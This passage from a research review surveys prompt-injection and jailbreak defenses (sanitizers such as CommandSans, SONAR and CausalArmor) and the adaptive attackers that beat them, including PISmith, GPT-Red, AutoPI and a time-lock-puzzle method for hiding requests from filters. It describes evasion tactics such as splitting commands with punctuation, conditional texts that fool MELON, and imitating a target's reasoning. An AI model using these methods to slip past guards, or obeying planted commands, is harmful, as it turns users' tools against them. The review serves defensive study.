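Das and colleagues trained CommandSans* after the study, partly to stop the punctuation trick. It reduced the success rate on the same submissions to 1.69%, or about six emails, but this was no longer an adaptive test because nobody had written those emails to beat the new version. The researchers write that CommandSans* stopped all the successful punctuation attacks, and they describe only one successful reframing attack, which leaves some successes unexplained.

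The percentage of successful submissions also understates what a persistent attacker can do. It includes every failed attempt before attackers found a working method, and about two thirds of the submissions would have failed even without a defense. Once attackers had discovered the punctuation trick, they could reuse it. They also could not run a gradient attack such as GCG on the tagger, because they lacked its parameters. Anyone can follow the published training method to build a similar model and practice on that, though the attacks might not work on the original tagger.

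### Comparing sentences with the user's request

SONAR, the sanitizer in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, works on whole sentences and takes the user's request into account. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

SONAR builds a graph that connects the user's request and the sentences of the outside text, with these estimates as the connection strengths. It then removes sentences that do not fit the request, along with their closely connected neighbors. It removes the neighbors because a planted command may span several sentences, some of which may look harmless alone.

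Suppose a user asks when a conference begins. The web page gives the date, describes the venue, tells the assistant to ignore the question, and then gives an address where it should send the user's contacts. The instruction to ignore the question conflicts with the user's request, so SONAR should mark it. The sentence with the address is connected to that instruction, so SONAR should remove both and keep the date and the venue description.

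Like CommandSans, SONAR does not generate text, so it cannot carry out a planted command while cleaning its input. Its designers report that paraphrasers often carry out the attacker's command instead of rewording it. In their tests on several models and datasets, SONAR reduced attack success to nearly zero and outperformed nine other defenses.

They also attacked the inference model's scores with GCG. This is an appropriate adaptive test because those scores decide which sentences SONAR removes. The attacker has to find words that make a command look compatible with the user's request while still getting the target model to obey the command. But the test covers only one way to adapt. An attacker could also pursue a goal close to the user's own, for example by making a false but relevant claim about where to send a payment, so that no sentence would look out of place.

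### Rewriting only the suspect text

Most sanitizers process every document, although most documents contain no attack. *CausalArmor* describes a guard that waits until the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or running a program. The guard then estimates whether the user's request or a piece of outside text caused that action.

The guard does this by leaving out one piece of the context at a time. For a piece *X* and a proposed action *Y*, its influence is

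Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | full context) − log P(*Y* | context without *X*)

Suppose the agent proposes to email a file to a stranger, and the probability of this action is 0.5. If the guard leaves out the user's request, the probability is still 0.45, so the request's influence is log(0.5/0.45), or about 0.1. If it leaves out a certain web page, the probability falls to 0.001, so the page's influence is about 6.2, and the page is clearly driving the action. The guard divides both numbers by the length of the proposed action so that it can use one threshold for short and long actions.

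If a piece of outside text influences the agent's action more than the request does, allowing for an adjustable margin, a language model rewrites that text to remove the command. The guard also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the text, because the agent might otherwise repeat the malicious plan from its own notes. The agent then chooses an action again. A smaller model estimates the influences to save time.

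The designers report attack success close to zero on the AgentDojo and DoomArena benchmarks, as low as or lower than with guards that clean everything. The agent's speed and its performance on harmless tasks stayed close to an undefended agent's. The selective approach therefore avoids many of the drawbacks that Shi and colleagues found with paraphrasing.

The designers also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds at any point in a task:

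P(attack succeeds) ≤ *T* · *m* · *e*^−(β + γ)

*T* is the number of steps and *m* the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no outside text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is 1.7%. With β + γ = 3, it is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

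The formula assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the rewriting worked. An adaptive attacker would try to make that assumption false, either by getting the rewriting model to keep the command or by keeping the outside text's influence too low to trigger a rewrite. SmoothLLM's guarantee similarly assumed that the defense's edits would break the attack. High benchmark scores make the assumption plausible for the attacks tested, but a text optimized against both the influence estimate and the rewriting model would be a much harder test.

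### Cleaning more than once

A single rewrite can miss a command or leave part of it behind, so *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (2025) uses repeated passes. Its guard inspects outside text for instructions, then rewrites, masks or removes any it finds and inspects the result. The guard continues until the text looks clean or it reaches a maximum number of passes. If instructions still remain, the agent stops.

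Repeated passes force an attacker to get a command past several inspections instead of one, and the option to stop lets the guard block a text when it detects that cleaning has failed. But the passes are not independent. If the guard does not recognize an instruction in the first inspection, it may not run a second.

The designers found such a weakness in their worst-case analysis, where a strong attacker still succeeded 15% of the time by describing a workflow without giving any direct orders. The human attackers had found nearly the same gap in CommandSans, where one email got through by describing rules. In both cases, the sanitizer looked for text phrased as an instruction and missed a description that the agent treated as one.

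### Why instructions are easier to recognize than intentions

Even so, these sanitizers have held up better in tests than paraphrasers have, partly because their task is easier. A guard against jailbreaks has to judge what the user wants, since the same question may come from a nurse or a poisoner. It also cannot delete every instruction, because a prompt usually consists of instructions. A sanitizer only has to detect passages that tell an AI system what to do. An assistant summarizing a web page can ignore all such passages, whether or not their writers meant harm.

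Training data is also easier to find, because examples of people instructing AI systems are plentiful, while examples of realistic attacks are scarce and go out of date. Mistakes do less harm too, because deleting a few harmless words is usually better than blocking a whole document.

Das and colleagues tested this reasoning by training a similar tagger to recognize malicious text instead of instructions in general. The table gives attack success rates, using the first version of CommandSans.

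| Benchmark | No defense | Tagger for malicious text | Tagger for any instruction to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 34.7% | 21.9% | 5.8% |
| BIPIA, with GPT-4o | 57.1% | 56.5% | 13.8% |
| SEP | 68.3% | 65.1% | 8.8% |
| InjecAgent, with GPT-4 | 46.4% | 14.2% | 29.1% |

SEP measures whether a model follows an instruction hidden in its data, and many of these instructions are harmless questions. A tagger for malicious text will probably leave these in, so the large gap on SEP is unsurprising. The gaps on AgentDojo and BIPIA are better evidence that the broader target is easier to learn. InjecAgent is the exception, probably because its attacks all begin with stock phrases that a tagger for malicious text can learn. The two taggers also had different training data, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference.

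The rule works less well when the user wants the assistant to act on what a document says, such as a list of chores or a colleague's request. CommandSans leaves instructions to people in place, so those documents stay useful, but an email asking John to pay an invoice into a new bank account will also reach his assistant unchanged. If John has told the assistant to deal with his email, someone still has to judge whether the request is honest.

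## Attackers that search and learn, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, attacked twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

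None of the twelve defenses is a paraphraser or a sanitizer, so the results apply to rewriting guards only by analogy. The closest is Protect AI's detector, which redacts text it classifies as an attack. A later attack, PISmith, did target two sanitizers.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps:

1. **Propose** some candidate texts.
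2. **Score** each one by trying it on the defended system.
3. **Select** the most promising.
4. **Update** the method of proposing, and start again.

They ran four versions of this loop. The gradient version was GCG, which they used against only one defense. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on the model.

In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking language model writes a text, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and repeats this five times. It runs 32 of these sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its parameters to favor whatever scored best. The attacking model also receives the section of each defense's paper that explains the method.

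The search version does not change the attacking model's parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts and writes eight new variants at a time. A critic model then describes how the target responded and scores the attempt from 1 to 10. Scores work better than a plain record of success or failure because they rank the failures by how close they came to succeeding. The search stops after 800 queries, though it usually makes little progress after the first 100 to 200.

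The fourth version was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed in a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text.

### Results by type of defense

The table gives the automated results. For defenses tested on AgentDojo, the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table names another model.

| Type | Defense | How it works | Attack | Attack success |
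|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimized against known attacks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
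| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | Search | 96% on its own 70B model |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Search | 90%, 94%, 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
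| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a dummy task | Search | 76%, then 95%, on Llama 3.3 70B |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The prompting defenses had no measurable effect on which attacks worked. A typical successful attack presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task, so reminding the agent of the user's task does not help.

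Attacks on the MELON defense succeeded more often when the search had a description of how it works. MELON lets the agent run normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize the retrieved material. If both runs call the same tool, the material itself probably contains a command, and MELON flags it. The search initially had no description of MELON but still succeeded 76% of the time, by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run. Once given the description, it soon produced conditional texts, which tell the agent to ignore the command if its task is to summarize, and its success rate rose to 95%.

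PIGuard held up best of the detectors, but it cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's detector caused the same drop and stopped far fewer attacks.

The results also depended on the model. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defense. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the model alone and between 47% and 81% of the time when a defense was added. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures, but they did not test this.

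The detector results are the most relevant to rewriting guards. A sanitizer, like a detector, first has to recognize planted text, and many texts that got past the detectors read like routine office notes about a new company policy. A paraphraser doesn't have to recognize planted text, but it would probably keep the policy when rewriting the note.

### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues could compare the competition with the search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison gives the humans an advantage, because up to 500 people worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

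Counting a scenario as broken if anyone succeeds is a much stricter test of a defense than measuring the share of submissions that succeed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 0.4% of human submissions got past MELON, compared with 11.1% with no defense. That share is low, but MELON still fails the stricter test because someone beat it. The sanitizer CommandSans would also fail, despite its low share of successful submissions.

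### Why rare successes stall learning

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a problem that strong defenses create for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and proposes two remedies. Its attack model is small, with 4 billion parameters, and can only query the defended system and read the output.

In each training step, the attack model writes a group of 15 planted texts for the same task. A text earns a reward *r* of 1 if the target carries out the planted command and 0 if it doesn't. The standard algorithm, called GRPO, then computes an advantage for each text:

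*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 15 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.7 and each failure's is about −0.27. The 14 failures together weigh as much as the success, although each failure shows only that one wording didn't work.

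Yin and colleagues found two problems. The model copies the few texts that succeeded, its output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it finds an approach that works widely. Even if something keeps it exploring, the occasional successes have too little influence among the failures.

They counter repetition with a bonus for variety. The bonus applies only when the model's output becomes too predictable, because otherwise the model would drift into incoherent text. To strengthen the weak signal, they multiply the advantage of successful texts by up to 5. With one success in 15, the multiplier is about 4.5 and the advantage rises from 3.7 to 16.7. Both the bonus and the multiplier fade as successes become more common.

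They trained PISmith on 100 examples from one of 13 sets of questions and documents, then used all 13 to test it against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the same defense that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. Standard GRPO succeeded with 5% of its texts. The success rate rose to 9% with only the multiplier added, 57% with only the variety bonus, and 87% with both. When the attack could try ten texts per case, it succeeded nearly every time. TAP, which had beaten the paraphraser in front of Gemini 2.0, succeeded in 11% of cases.

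### Two sanitizers against a trained attacker

Of the eight defenses in the study, two are sanitizers. PromptArmor asks a separate language model to find planted commands and remove them from the document. DataFilter removes whatever it classifies as potentially malicious and passes on the rest. (PISanitizer was not among the defenses tested.)

The table covers every defense except Meta-SecAlign. The target was an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, and the figures are averages over the same 13 sets.

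| Defense | Type | Tasks done correctly, no attack | Plain planted command | PISmith, one text | PISmith, ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | Sanitizer | 74% | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | Sanitizer | 63% | 37% | 49% | 71% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the request | 74% | 56% | 91% | 99% |
| Instructional | Adds a warning | 73% | 61% | 92% | 99% |
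| PIGuard | Detector | 72% | 27% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 66% | 30% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 55% | 26% | 52% | 63% |

PromptArmor gave no protection against PISmith. It hardly worked even against plain commands, half of which succeeded, so this is a weak test of using a language model as a sanitizer. A more capable model might have removed more.

DataFilter cut average single-text success almost in half, but its results varied by task. On four sets of questions about short documents, it preserved nearly all of the target's accuracy, but PISmith still succeeded in 89 to 97% of cases with ten texts. DataFilter was most robust on a task that asks the model to find the right passage in a long text. Single-text success on that task was only 5%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 34%, so some of DataFilter's apparent robustness comes from deleting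 material that the user needed. Yin and colleagues similarly conclude that none of the defenses in the table kept both high utility and a low attack success rate.

One text that PISmith wrote to attack DataFilter states, as if it were a fact about the subject, that any correct answer to the user's question begins with an error message. The text contains no direct order. An earlier email got past CommandSans in much the same way.

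Unlike the attacker in Google DeepMind's Gemini test, PISmith has access to the user's request and the document, and writes a separate text for each case. The target was also easy to mislead, since it obeyed most plain commands when it had no defense. Even so, this is one of the few tests in which an attacker trained directly against a sanitizer.

PISmith also improved with broader training. Against GPT-5 nano on AgentDojo, an attacker trained on one type of office task succeeded 24% of the time with a single text. Adding a second, more varied set of tasks to its training raised that to 52%. The lower rate therefore reflected the attacker's narrow training as well as the target's robustness.

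### GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

OpenAI built a much larger attacker of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent commercial model.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack, and a defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders learn to resist one approach, the attacker has to find another. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders forced it to look for each one's weaknesses.

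The rules limit the attacker to places an outsider could plausibly reach, such as one search result, the body of an email or an unimportant file. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and it sometimes receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its words.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, attacking without access to the target, did about as well as the human competitors on average, and GPT-Red, which had access, did substantially better. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at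 the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

One of its most effective methods is to write text that resembles the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusion as its own. A paraphraser might spoil the imitation by changing the style, but Wallace and colleagues tested models without added guards.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6:

- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
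- In a replay of the human competitors' attacks, none succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate its reasoning when they came in the user's message. GPT-5.1, which had not trained on such attackers, resisted 5.2%.
- On attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89%.

These are large improvements, but the defender trained last in these tests. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. The figures for unfamiliar attacks and tasks are probably a better guide to how GPT-5.6 would perform against an attacker with new ideas.

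### Success rate and variety

An attacker that succeeds often may be using the same trick every time. Two papers from November 2026 show why this matters for training and measuring defenders.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained some agents on attacks from PISmith and others on attacks from RL-Hammer, an earlier learned attacker. PISmith had broken 69% of the training tasks on one small model, and RL-Hammer 33%. Yet reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks produced a less robust agent than training on RL-Hammer's. The most effective of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the PISmith-trained agent, compared with 27.5% for the RL-Hammer-trained one. PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three of four such comparisons.

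He et al. attribute this to repetition. PISmith gives a bonus for varied wording, but a model can keep changing its words while reusing one strategy, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. They reward their own attacker for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful text misleads the agent, and the program builds a dictionary of these strategies. A new success earns a larger reward if the strategies already in the dictionary explain it poorly.

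They then trained agents to ignore planted commands and still finish the user's task. The table shows how often the genetic search from Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded on 40 AgentDojo cases.

| Agent's model | Before training | Competing trained defense | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.5% | None tested | 10.0% |

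The three agents' performance on ordinary tasks changed by about one percentage point. But the search used a 4-billion-parameter model to write its attacks, which is far weaker than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that Nasr and colleagues used. The search also had 248 attempts per case instead of 800, and received no instructions about how PIPETTE works. With 40 cases, each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

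*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) directly measured the variety of planted texts, using a published taxonomy that divides them into 34 techniques and 132 narrower sub-techniques by how they mislead a model. Examples include forged conversation markers, disguised spelling, appeals to authority and fictional scenarios. AutoPI, which needs no training, has a language model write one text for each sub-technique, then rework the failures with feedback from a judge.

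On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6 35B as the target, AutoPI succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for the benchmark's fixed attack. It found a working text for over 90% of the techniques in the taxonomy, while no competing attacker exceeded 65%. This measure favors AutoPI because the same taxonomy guides its search, so Damianakis and Psounis added checks that don't depend on it. A trained attacker succeeded more often than AutoPI on AgentDojo when both had the same amount of computation.

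They also cite a result from Google that shows how a general search can miss a weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to forging turns of the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also have forged turns, so its search had not explored that technique properly.

For a rewriting guard, a breakdown by technique would be more informative than a single success rate. Rewording should remove forged markers and odd spellings, but an appeal to authority can survive it. A test made up mostly of forged markers would therefore overstate how well a rewriting guard works.

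### Whether the better text optimizers now exist

In 2023 Jain and colleagues wrote that much better optimizers for text would reverse their cautious optimism about paraphrasing and similar defenses. Such optimizers now exist. Most of the progress has come from language models that write attacks, read the result and revise, while gradient attacks, the method used on images, have remained slow and unreliable on text.

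These attacks need far fewer queries than GCG, whose standard settings use 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short suffix. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search typically needed 13 to 110 queries to find its first working text, depending on the model and defense, not counting cases where it never succeeded. PISmith used 32,000 queries in total, or about 19 per case, to train and then attack 1,700 cases with ten texts each. A query to an agent takes more computation than a step of GCG on a small model, and the attacking model also has to run, but defenses can no longer rely on the estimate that attacks on text would need vastly more computation than attacks on images.

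Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that these attackers are still less dependable than the standard attacks on image classifiers. The Google result and PISmith's gains from broader training show that a capable attacker can miss many attacks that would work. A low attack success rate is therefore still weaker evidence that a text defense works than it would be for an image classifier.

The new optimizers are well suited to attacking paraphrasers because, like TAP, they produce fluent text whose effect depends on its meaning. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues attacked a paraphraser, so it is unknown how much further a trained attacker could get against one.

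## Which causes of the image failures recur in rewriting guards

Image cleaners failed for five main reasons. Many made it harder for attackers to find images that fooled the classifier, but such images still existed. Some relied on attackers not knowing about the cleaner, and others relied on random choices that attackers could not predict. Cleaners built on neural networks added a second model that attackers could also fool. Designers often missed these weaknesses because they tested with attacks prepared against the classifier alone.

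The table shows how far each cause applies to guards for language models and VLMs. "Paraphrasers" includes guards that make random edits, such as SmoothLLM.

| Cause | Paraphrasers | Trained rewriters | VLM guards | Sanitizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled search signal | Yes, for some attacks | Unknown | Likely in BlueSuffix | Possibly |
| Secrecy | Only against nonsense strings | Yes for AlcaTRAz, otherwise unknown | Likely in ECSO | Partly |
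| Randomness | Yes | Not for AlcaTRAz, otherwise unknown | Likely in BlueSuffix | No for CommandSans and SONAR |
| Cleaning model open to attack | Yes | Likely, but untested | Likely, but untested | Yes, often with milder effects |
| Static testing | Mostly in early work | In most papers | In most papers | Less often |

### Search signals, secrecy and randomness

Gradient attacks stalled on image cleaners until BPDA and EOT gave them a usable gradient. In Google DeepMind's Gemini test, the paraphraser also stalled the two attacks that followed the model's probabilities, but not TAP, which used judgments of the replies instead. Text attackers already had methods that need no gradient, so they didn't have to invent a workaround as image attackers did. The attack loop that Nasr and colleagues describe needs only a score for each attempt, and they argue that a defense cannot count as robust if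 any version of the loop beats it.

Other guards may still look stronger than they are because they spoil the signal that guides an attacker's search. CommandSans either keeps a word fragment or deletes it, so its output doesn't show how close a deleted command came to surviving. BlueSuffix's adaptive test did not search through its image cleaner, DiffPure, and nobody has reported a search through IntentionReasoner or VLMGuard-R1.

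Secrecy protects a paraphraser against nonsense strings but not against fluent attacks such as TAP. AlcaTRAz and ECSO probably depend more on secrecy, since an attacker who knew either design would have an obvious bypass to try. CommandSans did well against people who had its source code, although its trained parameters stayed hidden.

Attackers can average over random paraphrases much as they averaged over random image transformations. Chang and colleagues did this for paraphrased search queries and restored their attack on every document collection they tested. Gao and colleagues argue that random transformations can't protect a classifier that is unaffected by them, and this seems to apply to paraphrasing too. Developers want a language model to answer a question the same way however the user words it, and the better a model does this, the less rewording can protect it.

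Randomness also gives the attacker repeated chances. If a planted email survives one paraphrase in ten, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 people who use AI assistants can expect it to get through about 100 times.

### Attacks on the guard's own model

Kassis and colleagues steered DiffPure's denoiser into producing images that fooled the classifier, and Zhan and colleagues did much the same to a paraphraser. All four kinds of guard face this risk, because any guard built on a model has to process the attacker's input.

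The damage depends on what the guard can output. A guard that writes free text can restate an attack in new words, as Vicuna did when it turned nonsense suffixes into recognizable jailbreak strategies. It can also follow the attacker's instructions, as GPT-4 did when Das and colleagues tried it as a sanitizer. CommandSans can only keep or delete text, so its worst mistakes are leaving a command in place or cutting something the user needed. That is an advantage, but attackers who split words with punctuation still got commands past it.

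VLM guards may be the most vulnerable. The models in ECSO and VLMGuard-R1 take the attacker's image as input, and an attacker can follow a gradient to adjust pixels gradually, which is not possible with words. The methods that broke the image cleaners may therefore work on these guards with little change.

The clearest recurring cause is static testing. Of the six trained rewriters and VLM guards compared earlier, only one was tested against attacks that searched through the complete guard. Paraphrasers and sanitizers have faced harder tests, so a trained rewriter's lower attack success rate doesn't show that its design is stronger.

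### The condition every guard has to meet

Let *A* be the set of prompts that make the target model *M* misbehave. *M* receives only the rewritten prompt *R(x)*, so the guarded system fails on every *x* for which *R(x)* is in *A*. If *X* is the set of all inputs the attacker can send, the guard works only if

*R(x)* ∉ *A* for every *x* in *X*

Spoiled signals and secrecy make inputs that violate this condition harder to find, but such inputs still exist. With randomness, each failure happens only with some probability, which the attacker can raise by searching or trying again.

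The condition applies to the guard's output. An input that is harmless to the target model without the guard can still be an attack if the guard rewrites it into *A*. A guard can also leave much of an attack's wording intact and still succeed, as long as its output lies outside *A*. A developer can shrink *A* by training the target model to resist more attacks.

Now suppose that *R* preserves meaning. Write [*x*] for the set of all texts that mean the same as *x*. Whatever *R* does, *R(x)* stays inside [*x*], which leaves three cases:

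- **No wording of the request works as an attack.** [*x*] lies outside *A*, and the guard isn't needed.
- **Only some wordings work.** The guard can succeed by choosing one that doesn't.
- **Every wording works.** [*x*] lies inside *A*, and no meaning-preserving guard can stop the attack.

This explains much of the evidence on paraphrasing. A GCG suffix usually puts a prompt in the middle case, because a well-trained model refuses most other ways of making the same request. Most harmful requests to Alpaca, which had little safety training, were in the last case. TAP and PAIR search for prompts in or near the last case.

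To stop an attack in the last case, *R* has to discard part of the meaning, such as a planted instruction, the reason given for following it or the harmful purpose. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a simple result about what this involves. Suppose a guard leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt *u* into a safe one. Then *R(u)* is safe, so the guard would leave it unchanged if someone sent it directly:

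*R*(*R*(*u*)) = *R*(*u*)

The guard has to turn both the attack *u* and the safe prompt *R(u)* into the same output, so the target model's input doesn't show which one the user sent. Bhatt and colleagues note that any software meant to detect or record attacks therefore has to run before the guard.

Merging prompts is safe for the user only if the discarded part was unimportant. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner both ask about a lethal dose. If the guard changes both questions into one about storing medicine safely, it withholds the answer from the nurse as well as the poisoner.

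### Why redrawing a picture was not enough

Generative image cleaners also discard a lot. Defense-GAN outputs only images its generator can produce. By the same reasoning, it works only if the classifier labels all of those images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found some that the classifier mislabeled. A fluent paraphraser has the same weakness, because it restricts the target's input to natural text and some natural text is in *A*.

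A developer can be sure of meeting the condition by allowing few enough outputs to check them all. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a system, called Prompt Templates. The developer writes a list of approved prompts with blanks for details such as names and dates, and a classifier picks the one that best fits the user's request. For an incoming email, the template might include only the sender's name, the request for a meeting and the proposed date.

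The details stay in separate storage that the model can't access, and software passes them to the tools that need them. An attacker could write a command in the subject line, but the model would receive only a placeholder. This is an extreme form of rewriting guard, because its output always comes from a vetted list. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that if the model always gives the same answer to the same template, a developer could replace it with a table of stored answers, which would be far less useful than a language model.

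### Where text differs from images

Text attacks have no limit like the cap on pixel changes in image attacks. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers almost always let attackers send a language model any prompt, since any prompt might produce a harmful answer. *X* therefore becomes everything a person can type, and the condition has to hold for all of it. The defender also has no basis for a guarantee like the one from randomized smoothing, which covers only changes up to a fixed size.

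Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images, which helps the defender. Words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, and attackers usually have to guess from the final answer how the guard rewrote their prompt. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were still better than programs at finding the worst attacks. GPT-Red has since done better than human competitors on average.

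This difficulty also makes tests less informative, so the defender gains some real protection but finds it harder to measure.

The defender's most important advantage is that a rewriter is allowed to change the user's request. An image cleaner must preserve the subject of every picture, because turning a cat into a dog is an error even if it stops an attack. For an image classifier, *A* therefore depends on what the original picture showed. A guard against jailbreaks, however, can replace a dangerous request with a safe one, and a sanitizer can delete a planted command.

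In a later version of their paper, Rando and colleagues consider the argument that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks because some outputs are wrong in every context. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is still hard to define what counts as revealing it, or to check that a model never will.

The advantage also depends on recognizing what to remove. Sanitizers benefit most, because instructions are easier to recognize than intentions. IntentionReasoner has to decide whether a request is harmful, and an attacker can target that decision. Removing intent improves on paraphrasing by replacing a problem that paraphrasers can't solve with a classification problem. However, classifiers have also failed against adaptive attacks.

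Success is also harder to define for text. A classifier either labels a picture correctly or it doesn't, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues explain how this can mislead. In the extreme case, a guard could run the same judge on every answer and block whatever the judge flags as unsafe. The guard would then get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful answers. An attack may also fool both the judge and the target model.

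IntentionReasoner and AlcaTRAz come close to this problem, because a model that helped develop each guard also judged it in tests. Prompt injections are often easier to score, because a tester can check whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, such as sending an email. The results for sanitizers are therefore more trustworthy in this respect than the results for guards against jailbreaks.

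### A limit on guards that change prompts gradually

Several papers prove that certain guards must fail, but each proof depends on assumptions that a real guard may not meet.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt and colleagues prove that no guard can be continuous, preserve utility and be complete all at once. A guard is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites, preserves utility if it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and is complete if every prompt becomes safe. This is the paper's main theorem, and its proof has been checked by computer. It applies when the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it forms one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

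If the harm score rises smoothly along a path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, it reaches the permitted threshold at some prompt on the way. The guard leaves prompts just below the threshold unchanged and, because it is continuous, must leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged too. That prompt's score is not below the threshold, so the guard isn't complete.

The guaranteed failure may be trivial, because nobody is harmed if the target model still refuses politely at the threshold. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires the further assumption that, along some path, harm rises faster than the guard can reduce it.

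The theorem also doesn't apply to real guards that are discontinuous, such as a sanitizer that deletes a sentence once its score passes a limit. Bhatt and colleagues simulated discontinuous guards on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behavior, where 66 of 82 tested positions were unsafe. A guard that could move each prompt by one position left 55 unsafe, and one that could move it by eight left none. The simulation didn't include a rewriter, so it doesn't show that software can find those safe prompts while staying useful.

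### Hiding a request from a faster filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to build attacks that a filter can't recognize. Its main result concerns filters that either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged.

It relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. To solve it, a computer repeatedly squares a number *r*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, and does this *t* times. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers whose product is *n* and can take a shortcut. For example, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and reaches 16. The maker first computes

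2¹⁰ mod (6 × 10) = 1024 mod 60 = 4

and then gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16, which takes only two squarings. A real puzzle uses far larger numbers, so the difference in time can be enormous.

The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally chooses among possible words at random. The attacker replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, disguised to look random. The finished prompt reads like any other innocent prompt.
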